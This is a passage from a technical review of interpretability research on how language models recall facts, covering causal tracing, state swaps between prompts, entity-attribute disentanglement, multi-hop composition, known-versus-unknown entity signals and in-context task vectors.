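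subject score = P(*o* | *s*\*, *r*, with *h* restored) − P(*o* | *s*\*, *r*)

relation score = P(*o* | *s*, *r*\*, with *h* restored) − P(*o* | *s*, *r*\*)

object score = P(*o* | *s*\*, *r*\*, with *h* restored) − P(*o* | *s*\*, *r*\*)

The object is not in the prompt, so its score is based on adding noise to both the subject and the relation, which determine it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that noise on "France" lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.80 to 0.05, and that restoring one state raises it to 0.65. That state's subject score is the increase, 0.60. Wang and Xu counted any score above 0.05 as high.

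High subject scores appeared mostly at the subject's tokens and high relation scores mostly at the relation's tokens, both in early and middle layers. High object scores appeared only at the final position, in middle and late layers. Word order made little difference. Wang and Xu therefore defined the subject states as those at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 14, the relation states as those at the relation's tokens in layers 0 to 10, and the object states as those at the final position in layers 15 to 31.

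Some of this pattern follows from how the scores work. Restoring the last-layer state at the final position brings back the original probability of "Paris" exactly, whichever words the noise has damaged, so that state must get the highest possible score on all three measures. High subject scores therefore can't occur only at the subject's tokens. Meng and colleagues found large effects in late layers at the final position when they damaged only the subject.

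The object score is distinctive because it is high only where information about both the subject and the relation has arrived. When both are damaged, restoring the state at "France" does not recover "capital", so the score there stays low. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same effect in their hypothetical circuit for "Nobel Peace Prize", where restoring single components finds only the neuron that has already received both "Nobel" and "Peace". A state that held both "France" and "capital" but had not yet produced "Paris" would also score highly, so the score alone does not justify calling every state from layer 15 upwards a return value.

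The early-layer results also follow partly from the experiment's design. The noise is added at the subject's tokens, so restoring a state there in the first few layers removes the damage before it spreads. For a one-token subject, restoring the initial vector would just undo the noise. The more informative result is that restoration still works around layer 14 for the subject and layer 10 for the relation.

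In "The capital of France is", noise on "capital" also affects the states at "France", which comes later. If the model carried the relation mainly through the subject's state, restoring that state would help recover the answer "Paris". But high relation scores stayed mostly at the relation's own tokens, so no single subject state seems to carry much of the relation. Restoring one state at a time could still miss a contribution spread over several.

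Adding noise is also a questionable way to damage a prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL and restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out when the subject was replaced. When they varied the number of layers restored at once, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

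Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the model's knowledge of the subject because it produces inputs unlike those in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Heads that normally put 58% of their attention on the right name put 26% on it under noise and 21% on the other name. A restored state may therefore seem important because it repairs disruption that the noise caused. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss results obtained with noise, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. Their factor of two to five also can't be applied to Wang and Xu's whole-state experiments. But Wang and Xu set their noise at five times the standard deviation of the token vectors, compared with three in Zhang and Nanda's tests, so the concern applies at least as strongly to their results.

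Measuring the scores in probabilities adds another distortion. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the word's initial probability. The object score starts from a prompt with both parts damaged, where "Paris" is probably less likely than with only one damaged. The same contribution could therefore pass the 0.05 threshold on the subject score and miss it on the object score.

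The choice of measure can change which tokens look important. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject, the total effect at its last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured in probabilities, but only 1.22 times when measured as the difference between the logits of the two answers. Layers 10 and 14 are best treated as rough boundaries. The swaps deserve more weight because they copy states between two ordinary questions without adding noise.

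### The four swaps

Wang and Xu designed each pair of prompts so that the swap should make the model produce a particular fact. For example, to get "Tokyo" from a subject swap, they would take the state for "Japan" from a question about something other than its capital and insert it into a question about another country's capital. The table illustrates all four designs with this fact and gives the lowest and highest accuracy across six relations: capitals, countries of origin of foods, company headquarters, makers of products, countries of landmarks and colours of fruit.

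| State copied | Donor prompt asks for | Receiving prompt asks for | Accuracy, relation first | Accuracy, subject first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | currency of Japan | capital of France | 92.4–97.1% | 95.3–97.3% |
| Relation | capital of France | currency of Japan | 92.3–93.7% | 93.2–94.9% |
| Object | capital of Japan | currency of France | 99.1–100% | 99.3–100% |
| Subject and relation | capital of Japan | currency of France | 89.2–92.5% | 88.5–92.7% |

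The subject and relation swaps are demanding tests because the model can produce "Tokyo" only by combining part of one question with part of the other.

Accuracy is the share of swaps that make the model produce the same first token as changing the words of the prompt does. Wang and Xu also compared probabilities and found that swapping states and changing words had similar effects.

Names differ in length, so Wang and Xu could not always copy states token for token. According to the paper's appendix, they took the state at the last token of the donor prompt's subject and wrote it over every token of the receiving prompt's subject, and did the same for the relation. (A footnote in the main text instead describes the copied vector as a mean over the tokens. The two descriptions agree for one-token names.) If "Michael Jordan" received another athlete's state this way, both of its tokens would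 hold the same vector, which would almost never happen when a model processes real text. The swaps usually succeeded anyway, which would make sense if later layers rely mainly on the last token of a name.

The swaps are also a harder test of a state than the noise experiments. In a noise experiment, the restored state only has to add information that the prompt has lost. In a subject swap, the receiving prompt contains an intact "France", and the words after it may already carry information about France that would keep the answer at "Paris". When the model switches to "Tokyo", the copied state has both supplied information about Japan and overridden whatever information about France remained.

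Copying the subject and relation states together from one donor question had the lowest accuracy of these swaps. Averaged over the six relations, the subject swap, the relation swap and the double swap scored about 95%, 93% and 91% with the relation first, and 96%, 94% and 91% with the subject first. The double swap should have been the easiest after the object swap, because its two states come from the same question and cannot conflict with each other. If the failures came from mixing parts of two different questions, copying both parts should have reduced them. Instead, each copied state seems to reduce accuracy slightly, perhaps because a single vector overwrites several tokens. If so, the accuracies may understate how separable the subject and relation are.

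### Swaps that succeed by construction

The near-perfect object swaps are the least informative of the four, because a swap at the last layer gives the donor's answer in any transformer. Agarwal (2026) found in *Relation Before Entity* that even states from unrelated prompts tended to overwrite the answer in the latest layers. An exact copy at the last layer would give the donor's answer 100% of the time, so the few results just below 100% must come from some other detail of Wang and Xu's procedure.

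In the earliest layers, a subject swap is close to editing the prompt. Before the first layer, the state at "Japan" is the vector for that token, so replacing the vector for "France" with it is the same as typing "Japan". *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own transfers, whose match with a real edit falls from 100% at the input to between 46% and 70% halfway through the layers. A successful swap in the first few layers is therefore little evidence of how recall works.

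The causal mask makes some swaps close to edits of the question's text, at any depth. In "Given Japan, its currency is", the state at "Japan" depends only on the words "Given Japan", so it contains no information about which relation the question asks for. It is identical in every layer to the state at "Japan" in "Given Japan, its capital is". Copying it into "Given France, its capital is" therefore inserts exactly what the model would have computed there if the question had been about Japan. If an experimenter copied the state of a one-token subject in every layer, starting with its initial vector, the swap and the edit would be the same computation, and accuracy would be 100% however the model recalled facts.

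Swapping the subject state is a real test when the relation comes first, because the state may then contain information about the relation as well as the country. If that extra information affected the answer, copying Japan's state from a question about its currency into one about capitals would sometimes produce "yen" or a confused answer. Swapping the relation state is likewise a real test when the subject comes first.

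| Word order | Can the subject state contain the relation? | Can the relation state contain the subject? |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | Yes | No |
| Given France, its capital is | No | Yes |

Only the cells marked "yes" test whether the two parts are separable. Accuracy in those cells was 92.4% to 97.1% for subject swaps and 93.2% to 94.9% for relation swaps. Subject swaps scored about two points lower on average when the subject state could contain the relation than when it could not, and relation swaps scored about one point higher when the relation state could contain the subject. Possible blending therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all. This comparison is the paper's best evidence for separability. It is stronger than the accuracies alone because it uses swaps that were almost guaranteed to succeed by design as a baseline. The subject state may still contain information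 about the relation, but that information rarely disrupts the answer to a different question.

A finer experiment could follow up on the few failures by swapping only the part of a state that represents the subject. Makelov and colleagues showed that such partial swaps can mislead. For example, one direction in the state at "France" might vary with the country but have no effect on later layers, while another strongly affects the answer but normally has the same value for every country. If a researcher swaps a combination of the two, the variation in the first can push the second to an unusual value and change the answer to "Tokyo". The combined direction then looks like the model's representation of the country, although the model never uses it that way on ordinary prompts. Wang and Xu copied whole states, so this illusion does not affect their results. It would matter to anyone trying to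 show that a blended state contains separate subject and relation parts.

### How deep a swap still works

A swap is more informative in higher layers, because more information from the subject could already have reached the words after it. If copying Japan's state in the middle of the network still produces "Tokyo", the states of those later words cannot yet have fixed the answer as "Paris". Wang and Xu swapped states layer by layer and found that the subject and relation had clear effects in early and middle layers, and the object in middle and late layers. They don't state whether they obtained the accuracies in the table by replacing states in one layer at a time or across the whole range, such as layers 0 to 14, at once.

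Replacing a whole range of layers is a much easier test than replacing one. Later words that attend to "France" in any of the replaced layers receive information about Japan instead, whereas with a swap at layer 14 alone, they could already have received information about France in the fourteen earlier layers. Zhang and Nanda found a related effect in GPT-2 XL, where restoring the MLPs in three, five or ten adjacent layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately. If Wang and Xu replaced whole ranges, their accuracies measure the joint effect, and perhaps no single layer's state is sufficient.

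Agarwal's measurements show the effect of depth more clearly. He tested every other layer of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2. In 83 pairs of prompts, the relation was the same but the subject differed, as in the capital of France and the capital of Japan. Some prompts asked for word forms or chemical symbols, so a "subject" could also be a verb or an element. For each pair, he copied the state at either the subject's position or the final position from one prompt into the other, and counted how often the model gave the first prompt's answer.

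In early and middle layers, copying the subject's state succeeded in 90–100% of cases, while copying the final position's state succeeded in about 2.4%. In late layers, the success rate was 2–4% for the subject's position and 88–97% for the final position. The switch came about two-thirds of the way through the two Llama models, three-quarters of the way through Phi-2 and nine-tenths of the way through Qwen2.5-3B.

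A transformer's design does not guarantee these results, because it does not require the subject's own position to control the answer two-thirds of the way up. A model could pass the subject's identity to the final position in the first few layers, and a swap halfway up would then fail. The late swaps may fail because the final position has already received the relevant information from the subject, as Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments suggested. Agarwal found that the relation is established at the final position in earlier layers.

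The lower layers of Wang and Xu's range for the "object state", which starts at layer 15, quite possibly hold something less than a finished answer. In Agarwal's two 32-layer models, the final position's state began to carry the donor's answer at around layers 20 to 26. Agarwal tested different models, though, so the changeover may happen at a lower layer in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B.

Agarwal's donor prompts in this experiment contained the same question as the receiving prompts, so the experiment doesn't test whether the subject's state is separable from the relation. A state that blended Japan with "capital" would have worked just as well. Wang and Xu changed the relation, but it is unclear how deep in the network they made the tabulated swaps. To show that a subject's state remains usable in a different question deep in the network, a single experiment would have to change the relation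 and swap the states at a known, deep layer.

### Why swaps cannot identify the function

Suppose that every swap had worked, at every depth up to the changeover. It would still be open whether the relation is a function applied to the subject. Let *u* be the subject state, *v* the relation state, and *g* everything the later layers do with them, so that the answer is *g*(*u*, *v*). Each state may depend on both parts of its own prompt. If the receiving prompt has subject *s*₁ and relation *r*₁, and the donor has *s*₂ and *r*₂, the subject swap gives

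*g*(*u*(*s*₂, *r*₂), *v*(*s*₁, *r*₁))

and editing the text gives

*g*(*u*(*s*₂, *r*₁), *v*(*s*₂, *r*₁))

High accuracy means that the two expressions usually agree. They always agree, for any *g*, if *u* depends only on the subject and *v* only on the relation. The swaps therefore test how the model prepares the two states. Calling the relation a function is a claim about *g*, which the swaps do not constrain.

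The test doesn't favour *r*(*s*) over *s*(*r*) either. Currying turns any function of two arguments into a function of either one that returns a function of the other. Every number in Wang and Xu's table would therefore stay the same if we called France the function and "capital of" its argument.

Their method could not distinguish these interpretations, because it adds the same kind of noise to subject and relation, calculates their scores in the same way and copies their states by the same procedure. The one clear difference in the results is that relation states stop mattering around layer 10 and subject states around layer 14. This is evidence about when other positions read the states, but it doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because a program can load a function before or after its argument.

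Wang and Xu chose the relation as the function because, in their words, it is "essentially a transformation operation between entities". This is an assumption they brought to the experiment, though a sensible one that matches how people usually draw knowledge graphs, with subjects and objects as points and relations as arrows. Other researchers have disagreed about which part should be central. *Relation Also Knows* (2025) criticizes existing accounts of recall for concentrating on the subject and neglecting the relation, and proposes one centred on the relation.

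The other descriptions of recall predict the same successes. A joint lookup, the additive description and a record would all give "Tokyo" after a subject swap. In the record description, Japan's state would already contain "Tokyo" when the question is about currency, and the words "capital of" would select it after the swap.

The additive description explains successful swaps most easily, because a contribution computed in one question should work unchanged in another. If subject swaps had never failed, that result would have supported the additive description at least as strongly as the functional one.

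Wang and Xu's selection of facts removes the cases that could have counted against a joint lookup. They keep only facts that the model can recall, so the store has an entry for every pair the swaps create. A function and a lookup would give different results on a pair that the model had never learned but could work out, and the filter excludes pairs that the model cannot already answer.

If the model used the whole prompt as an indivisible key, or if the state at "Japan" already fixed the answer as "yen" because "currency" came earlier in the prompt, subject swaps would fail regularly when the relation came first. If the state at "capital" fixed the answer as "Paris" after "Given France", relation swaps would fail when the subject came first. The swap results count against these possibilities for the facts that Wang and Xu tested. They support the functional description's account of where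 the subject and relation are, and its claim that each can be replaced without the other. Its remaining claim, about which of them acts on the other, needs evidence about *g*, such as whether a relation's effect on new subjects follows a simple rule.

### The facts and models behind the percentages

The swaps used only facts that a model completed correctly in both word orders, so they covered facts that the models recall reliably. This filter kept 168 of 253 capitals and 351 of 674 company headquarters for Llama2-7B, and 155 and 348 for Mistral-7B. The swaps did not test facts that a model recalls only in some phrasings. Those facts may involve less cleanly separated states, or a weaker subject signal that the rest of the prompt can override.

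Some of the samples were small, with only 22 to 24 facts about the countries of foods and 15 to 19 about their colours left after filtering. Each fact can appear in several pairs of prompts, but Wang and Xu do not report how many swaps each percentage is based on or how much the results vary. They also don't say whether the accuracies come from Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B or both. Differences of one or two points, including those between the word orders, may therefore be noise.

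Wang and Xu tabulate six of the 26 relations without explaining the choice. Five of the six have a country, a city or a company as the answer, and the sixth has a colour. Different subjects can share an answer, so some swaps may appear to succeed by chance. For example, apples and strawberries are both red, so a swap between them would count as a success even if it did nothing. Wang and Xu do not report how often the target answer matched the receiving prompt's original answer. Such matches should be rare for capitals and more common for colours. Accuracies for capitals were among the highest, so chance matches probably do not explain the main result.

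Scoring only the first token creates a similar problem. "United States" and "United Kingdom" begin with the same word, so the first token can't show whether a swap moved a landmark from one to the other. Longer answers, such as a person's full name or a date, would need a test that checks the whole answer. Wang and Xu acknowledge that their description still needs testing on text generation and general question answering. Both of their models are also small and old by current standards. Agarwal found the same depth pattern in four other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but he too used short fill-in-the-blank prompts.

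Finally, accuracy doesn't measure how much a swap changes the model's output probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda consider all-or-nothing measures acceptable for confirming a hypothesis, but warn that they can hide partial effects. A swap that puts "Tokyo" barely ahead of "Paris" counts as much as one that makes "Tokyo" as likely as it would be in a question about Japan. Wang and Xu's comparison of probabilities helps, because swaps and edits had similar effects on average. But the averages could also be similar if swaps overshot for some facts and fell short for others.

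## How completely an entity's state works in a different question

If the subject is a separable argument, its state should work in any question about that subject, about as well as the subject's name does. Wang and Xu's accuracies can't show whether it works as well as the name, because they are based only on the model's top word. Other researchers have measured how much information about an entity its state carries into a new question, and whether an experimenter can transfer only part of that information.

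### Changing one attribute at a time

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether one attribute of an entity can change while the others stay the same. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each type. A city, for example, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. The donor prompt can be a question about one of these attributes or an ordinary statement, such as "Tokyo is a large city".

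Suppose one part of a city's state represents its continent. Copying that part from the Tokyo sentence into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". Copying it into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the donor's value. The Iso score, short for isolation, is the share that leave a different attribute unchanged, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

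Huang and colleagues ran the test on Llama2-7B, one of Wang and Xu's two models, and intervened at the last token of the entity's name. Copying the whole state gave a Disentangle score of about 40%. A whole-state swap should change every attribute, and if it always did, it would score only 50%, the average of a Cause score of 100% and an Iso score of 0%. A swap with no effect would also score 50%. The lower score suggests that roughly a fifth of the swaps produced neither entity's attribute, so even a whole state does not always bring a complete entity into a new prompt.

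The best method in the comparison searches for a few directions in the state and trains them both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the rest. It scored 60.1% on entities absent from its training and 65.6% on new phrasings, while changing only about 4% of the state. Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier. All five methods that learned from labelled examples did poorly on the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model. Attributes were also easier to separate at deeper layers. For country, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

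The functional description is compatible with entangled attributes, since capital(France) takes the whole of France as its argument. Entanglement is a bigger problem for the record description, because a record has separate fields. Llama2-7B seems to have something like fields, which become more distinct over the first half of the network, but some of them overlap. Country and language could also change together because later layers derive the language from the country. In that case, changing the country should change the language even if the two are stored separately in the state.

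### How much of the response carries over

Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard by measuring how much of the model's response to a real edit a transferred change reproduces. One example uses two pieces of software, SLIB and JDeveloper. Oracle Corporation developed JDeveloper, which is written in Java. Replacing SLIB with JDeveloper in "What is the name of SLIB's developer?" shifts the log-probability of "Oracle Corporation" relative to that of "Java". They aim to predict this shift without editing the question.

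To do so, the researchers make the same replacement in a source question, such as "What programming language was used to write SLIB?", and record how it changes the states halfway through the layers. They add those changes to the states of the unedited developer question, the target, and run the target's remaining layers. Each prediction combines two source questions in this way. The baseline is a prediction of no change at all:

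share of error removed = 1 − (mean error of the transfer ÷ mean error of predicting no change)

For Qwen2.5-0.5B, predicting no change gave an average error of 2.869 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the transfer reduced this by 45%, to 1.572 nats.

The tests covered six models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and three collections of questions. With plain-text prompts and sources that asked about a different relation, the transfer removed 38–51% of the error from predicting no change in the Qwen and Llama models. The evidence was weaker for the smallest Qwen and Llama models, which failed the test against predicting no change on the third collection. In Gemma, the transfer removed at most 22% of the error, and on one collection it did slightly worse than predicting no change. The plain prompts lacked the special start token that Gemma normally receives and works poorly without. With the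 token restored, the transfer removed 58–69% of the error. The token also made the real shifts larger, so the two formats are not strictly comparable.

A transfer that removes half the error might fall short because the entity's state is partly specific to its original question, or because some information about the entity has already moved to later words by the halfway point. To distinguish these explanations, Chen and colleagues added only the change that a real edit of the target produces at the entity's own tokens. Up to halfway, changes from another question removed only somewhat less error than these. The entity's state from another question is therefore not much worse than its state from the target question, and a good part of the shortfall must come from what the later words already contain.

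### What the receiving question contributes

Each replacement appears in two target questions that ask for different relations. For each question, the researchers measure the shift towards the answer to that question and away from the answer to the other. If the two shifts are *d*₁ and *d*₂, then

relation-selective part = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) ÷ 2

shared part = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) ÷ 2

Suppose the shifts are +3 for the developer question and −1 for the programming-language question. The developer question moves 3 towards its own answer, "Oracle Corporation". The programming-language question moves 1 away from its own answer, "Java", and so 1 towards "Oracle Corporation". The shared part is the average movement towards "Oracle Corporation", which is 2. The selective part is 1, because each question differs from that average by 1 in the direction of its own answer.

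Under the additive description, the subject contributes *a*(*s*, *o*) to an answer's score whatever the question is, so replacing the subject must move both questions towards "Oracle Corporation" by the same amount. The shifts would be something like +2 and −2, with a selective part of zero. (This is exact only for one-token answers, and Chen and colleagues scored whole answers.) The selective part accounted for 9–38% of the variance in the measured shifts, with the lower figures in the smaller models. Pure additivity is therefore wrong, but on this measure most of the response to a new subject is of the kind it predicts.

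In the small models, the transfer mainly reproduced the shared part. With plain prompts, it reduced the error in the shared part by 34–62% but did not reliably reduce the error in the selective part. In Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced the overall error on the first collection by 49% but increased the selective error by 11%. The transfer worked better in the larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the two later collections, it reduced their selective error by 34–36%, while the change from replacing a different entity reduced it by at most 5%. But only Llama-3.1-8B passed the planned selectivity test on both collections.

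In the most informative experiment, the source prompts, "Tell me about X." and "What do you know about X?", specified no relation. The researchers recorded the change in the entity's state in these prompts and added the same change to both target questions. Because the added change was identical, any movement of each question towards its own answer must come from the receiving question. The selective error fell in 60 to 83 of the 99 groups of questions, depending on the model. In all six models, it fell more than with random changes of the same size or with another entity's change. However, each relation had its own wording, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

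This is evidence about *g*, the later computation that Wang and Xu's swaps left unconstrained. In these models, *g* does more than add a subject's contribution to a relation's contribution, because the question affects what the model does with the subject. The result also counts against a joint lookup that finishes at the subject's tokens in the lower layers, since "Tell me about JDeveloper" supplies no relation for the key, but it is compatible with a joint lookup in higher layers. It doesn't distinguish a function from a record, because the inserted change could contain both "Oracle Corporation" and "Java", with the model selecting one based on the question, or it could contain an identity from which the model computes the answer to the question.

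A simpler transfer supports the same reading. The researchers added the source question's change in output scores directly to the target's scores, skipping the target's later layers, instead of changing the target's states. With sources about the other relation, and again with plain prompts, this removed almost none of the error in the small Qwen and Gemma models and increased it by 12–28% in the models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the sources asked about the target's own relation, the advantage of going through the target's layers shrank to less than one nat in most cases, and a planned test on the third collection did not confirm the advantage in any model. These results would be expected if those layers mainly apply the relation to the entity.

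### Half a response and 90% accuracy

Chen and colleagues say that their results and Wang and Xu's are not directly comparable, which may explain why these shares look hard to reconcile with swap accuracies above 90%. The main reason is that the two sets of results measure different things. A subject swap succeeds if "Tokyo" becomes the top answer, so "Tokyo" has to beat "Paris". The contrast measures roughly how far "Tokyo" leads "yen", and both of these belong to the new subject.

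Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing "Japan" into the capital question raises the log-probability of "Tokyo" by 9 and that of "yen" by 4. Copying in Japan's state instead raises them by 8 and 5.5. "Tokyo" easily overtakes "Paris" either way, so the swap counts as a complete success. But the contrast between "Tokyo" and "yen" grows by only 2.5 with the copied state, compared with 5 when "Japan" is written in, so the copied state reproduces half of that change.

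Other measures in the same study vary just as widely. Hidden-state transfer removed 88–97% of the divergence between the unedited and edited models' predictions for the first word of the answer. But when the unedited model wrote out a whole answer after a single transfer, it matched the edited model's answer exactly for only 5–23% of questions.

Another difference is that Wang and Xu kept only facts that their models recalled, whereas Chen and colleagues chose questions without looking at model outputs. In Chen and colleagues' small models with plain prompts, the candidate answers together typically had a probability of less than 1 in 10,000, so these models would rarely have given the right answer anyway. The way of inserting the state matters much less, since replacing the entity's states, as Wang and Xu did, gave errors within 0.06 nats of those from adding a change to them.

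### Using one answer as the next subject

In a program, the output of one function can be the input of the next. "The capital of the state containing Dallas" corresponds to capital(state(Dallas)). A model that works this way must represent Texas internally and then use it as the subject of the second lookup, although "Texas" does not appear in the prompt. Researchers call this intermediate result the bridge entity.

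Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this prompt in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes it with "Austin". They trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts, and the researchers traced which features influenced which others. Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but hardly affected a group of features that promotes capitals in general. That group did weaken when they suppressed the features for "capital", while the Texas features stayed mostly intact.

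The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the features for California, and activated these in the Dallas prompt while suppressing those for Texas. The model answered "Sacramento". The second step had used an intermediate result from another prompt to find the capital, which is hard to explain if the model had memorized "Austin" as an answer about Dallas. Features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly to change the answer, so the second step may not work equally well with every kind of input.

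In the same analysis, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route. They caution that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The Sacramento result shows that composition can happen, but not how often.

Models get many two-step questions wrong even when they can recall both facts. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in six LLaMA and Pythia models. To avoid shortcuts, they excluded questions that a model could answer with "Imagine" or "the performer of" left out. To see which entity a state represented, they inserted the state into a prompt containing short descriptions of other entities and had the model generate a description. In the 40-layer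 LLaMA 2 13B, the intermediate answer (here John Lennon) first became readable at "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and the final answer (Yoko Ono) at the last position around layer 17.

This order suggests why the second step fails. A program can call a function at any time, but a transformer passes through each layer only once. If the knowledge about John Lennon's marriage is usable only in lower layers, the model can't use it when the bridge entity forms after those layers. Biran and colleagues tested this by copying a state from a later layer back into an earlier layer at the same position and running the model on from there. For 32–66% of the failed questions, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs to try, so this result shows that the repair is possible but not how often a pair chosen in advance would work. The timing evidence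 is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones in only four of the six models.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. The model learned all of the single facts, but its two-step training examples used only some of them. It could later answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in those examples. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, however long training lasted.

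In a two-step question, the lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers then had to apply the second relation, which they had never learned to do for those facts. On single questions, the lower layers had already produced the answer, so the upper layers learned only to convert it into an output word. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, the model succeeded on every type of two-step question. By this account, an ordinary transformer can have a working relation in its lower layers and no copy of it higher up. It is fair to call that relation a function for single questions, but the function is available only at certain depths.

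Longer chains fit nested function calls less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined questions of two to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last position around layer 4 on average, slightly before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, around layer 6. Two-step questions showed the expected order, with the bridge entity readable at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many associated entities at once and later attention picks among them. This is closer to a record, or to several contributions adding up, than to a chain of calls. But a final answer closely associated with some word in the question could also become readable early without the model computing any of the steps.

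Scale alone has been slow to fix the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a simple test in which a model must follow a link and then retrieve a birth year. It found only the first signs of success at 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The models failed even without distracting text in the prompt.

### Subjects the model does not know

So far, the subject has been something the model knows. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied what happens when the model doesn't know the subject. They applied sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if the model got every attribute wrong.

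At the last token of the entity's name, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity directions was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan", and for the invented song "Turquoise Submarine" but not for "Yellow Submarine". The same directions distinguished known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs, most clearly in the middle layers.

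Adding either direction to the model's state can change how it answers. The "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline a question about a famous basketball player. The "known" direction could make it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The additions were about twice the size of the state itself, but random directions of the same strength served as a comparison. Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism to the attention heads that extract attributes. These heads attend less to an unknown entity, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a known one.

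An entity's state therefore includes a signal that affects whether later heads read it. This resembles a program checking an argument before running a function on it. Wang and Xu's swaps could not have revealed this signal, because both subjects in every swap were familiar to the model. Copying the state of an invented country into "The capital of France is" would test for it directly. The functional description alone does not predict whether the model would then guess a city, decline to answer, or still answer "Paris".

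Recognizing a subject is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. A model may know a player's team but not his birthplace, and a signal that depends only on the player cannot distinguish the two questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which the model declines to answer by default and recognizing the entity suppresses that default. If so, a familiar name could cause the model to answer even when it doesn't know the fact. The paper's own search of 32,768 features in a small model found one that produces the first word of a refusal, but none that marks wrong answers in general. One would expect this result if wrong answers come from ordinary recall running without the fact it needs.

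## Moving the relation from one question to another

If "capital of" is a function in a programmer's sense, it should exist independently of any particular country. An experimenter should be able to take the relation's state from a question about France, insert it into text about Peru, and get "Lima", even if the text about Peru never mentions capitals. Wang and Xu's relation swaps were not quite this strict a test, because each receiving prompt already asked for something in the same grammatical form. Other researchers had been moving relations into prompts with fewer such cues since 2023, at first with tasks that a model picks up from examples.

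### Tasks learned from examples

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can continue with "Yellow". This ability is called in-context learning. No word in the prompt names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model condenses the examples into one vector and then applies that vector to the new input:

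answer = *f*(*x*; *θ*), where *θ* = *A*(*S*)

Here *S* is the set of examples, *x* is the new input, *A* is the part of the computation that turns the examples into the vector *θ*, and *f* is the part that applies it. A transformer does not have to work this way, since the last arrow can attend to both the examples and "Corn" in every layer. To enforce this separation, the researchers ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy input, "Plum", and saved the state at the last arrow in an intermediate layer. Then they ran it on "Corn →" alone and inserted the saved state at the same layer. In the second run, the model had no access to the examples, and the inserted state contained nothing about corn.

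Across seven models and 18 tasks, including capitals, plurals and translation, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. Without the inserted vector, the models reached only 10–20%. The vector could also override examples still in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense but the vector came from a task that adds "-ing", the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the figures were 77% and 78%.

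Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector out of attention-head outputs. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for a task. Next they took prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task, and substituted one head's average output for its actual output:

effect of a head = P(correct answer) with its output replaced − P(correct answer) in the shuffled prompt

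They averaged this effect over all their tasks and kept the ten most influential of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on that task. The same ten heads serve every task, and only their outputs differ. (Such a search takes many patching runs. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) instead ranks heads by how far their output on a task's prompts departs from their average over ordinary text.)

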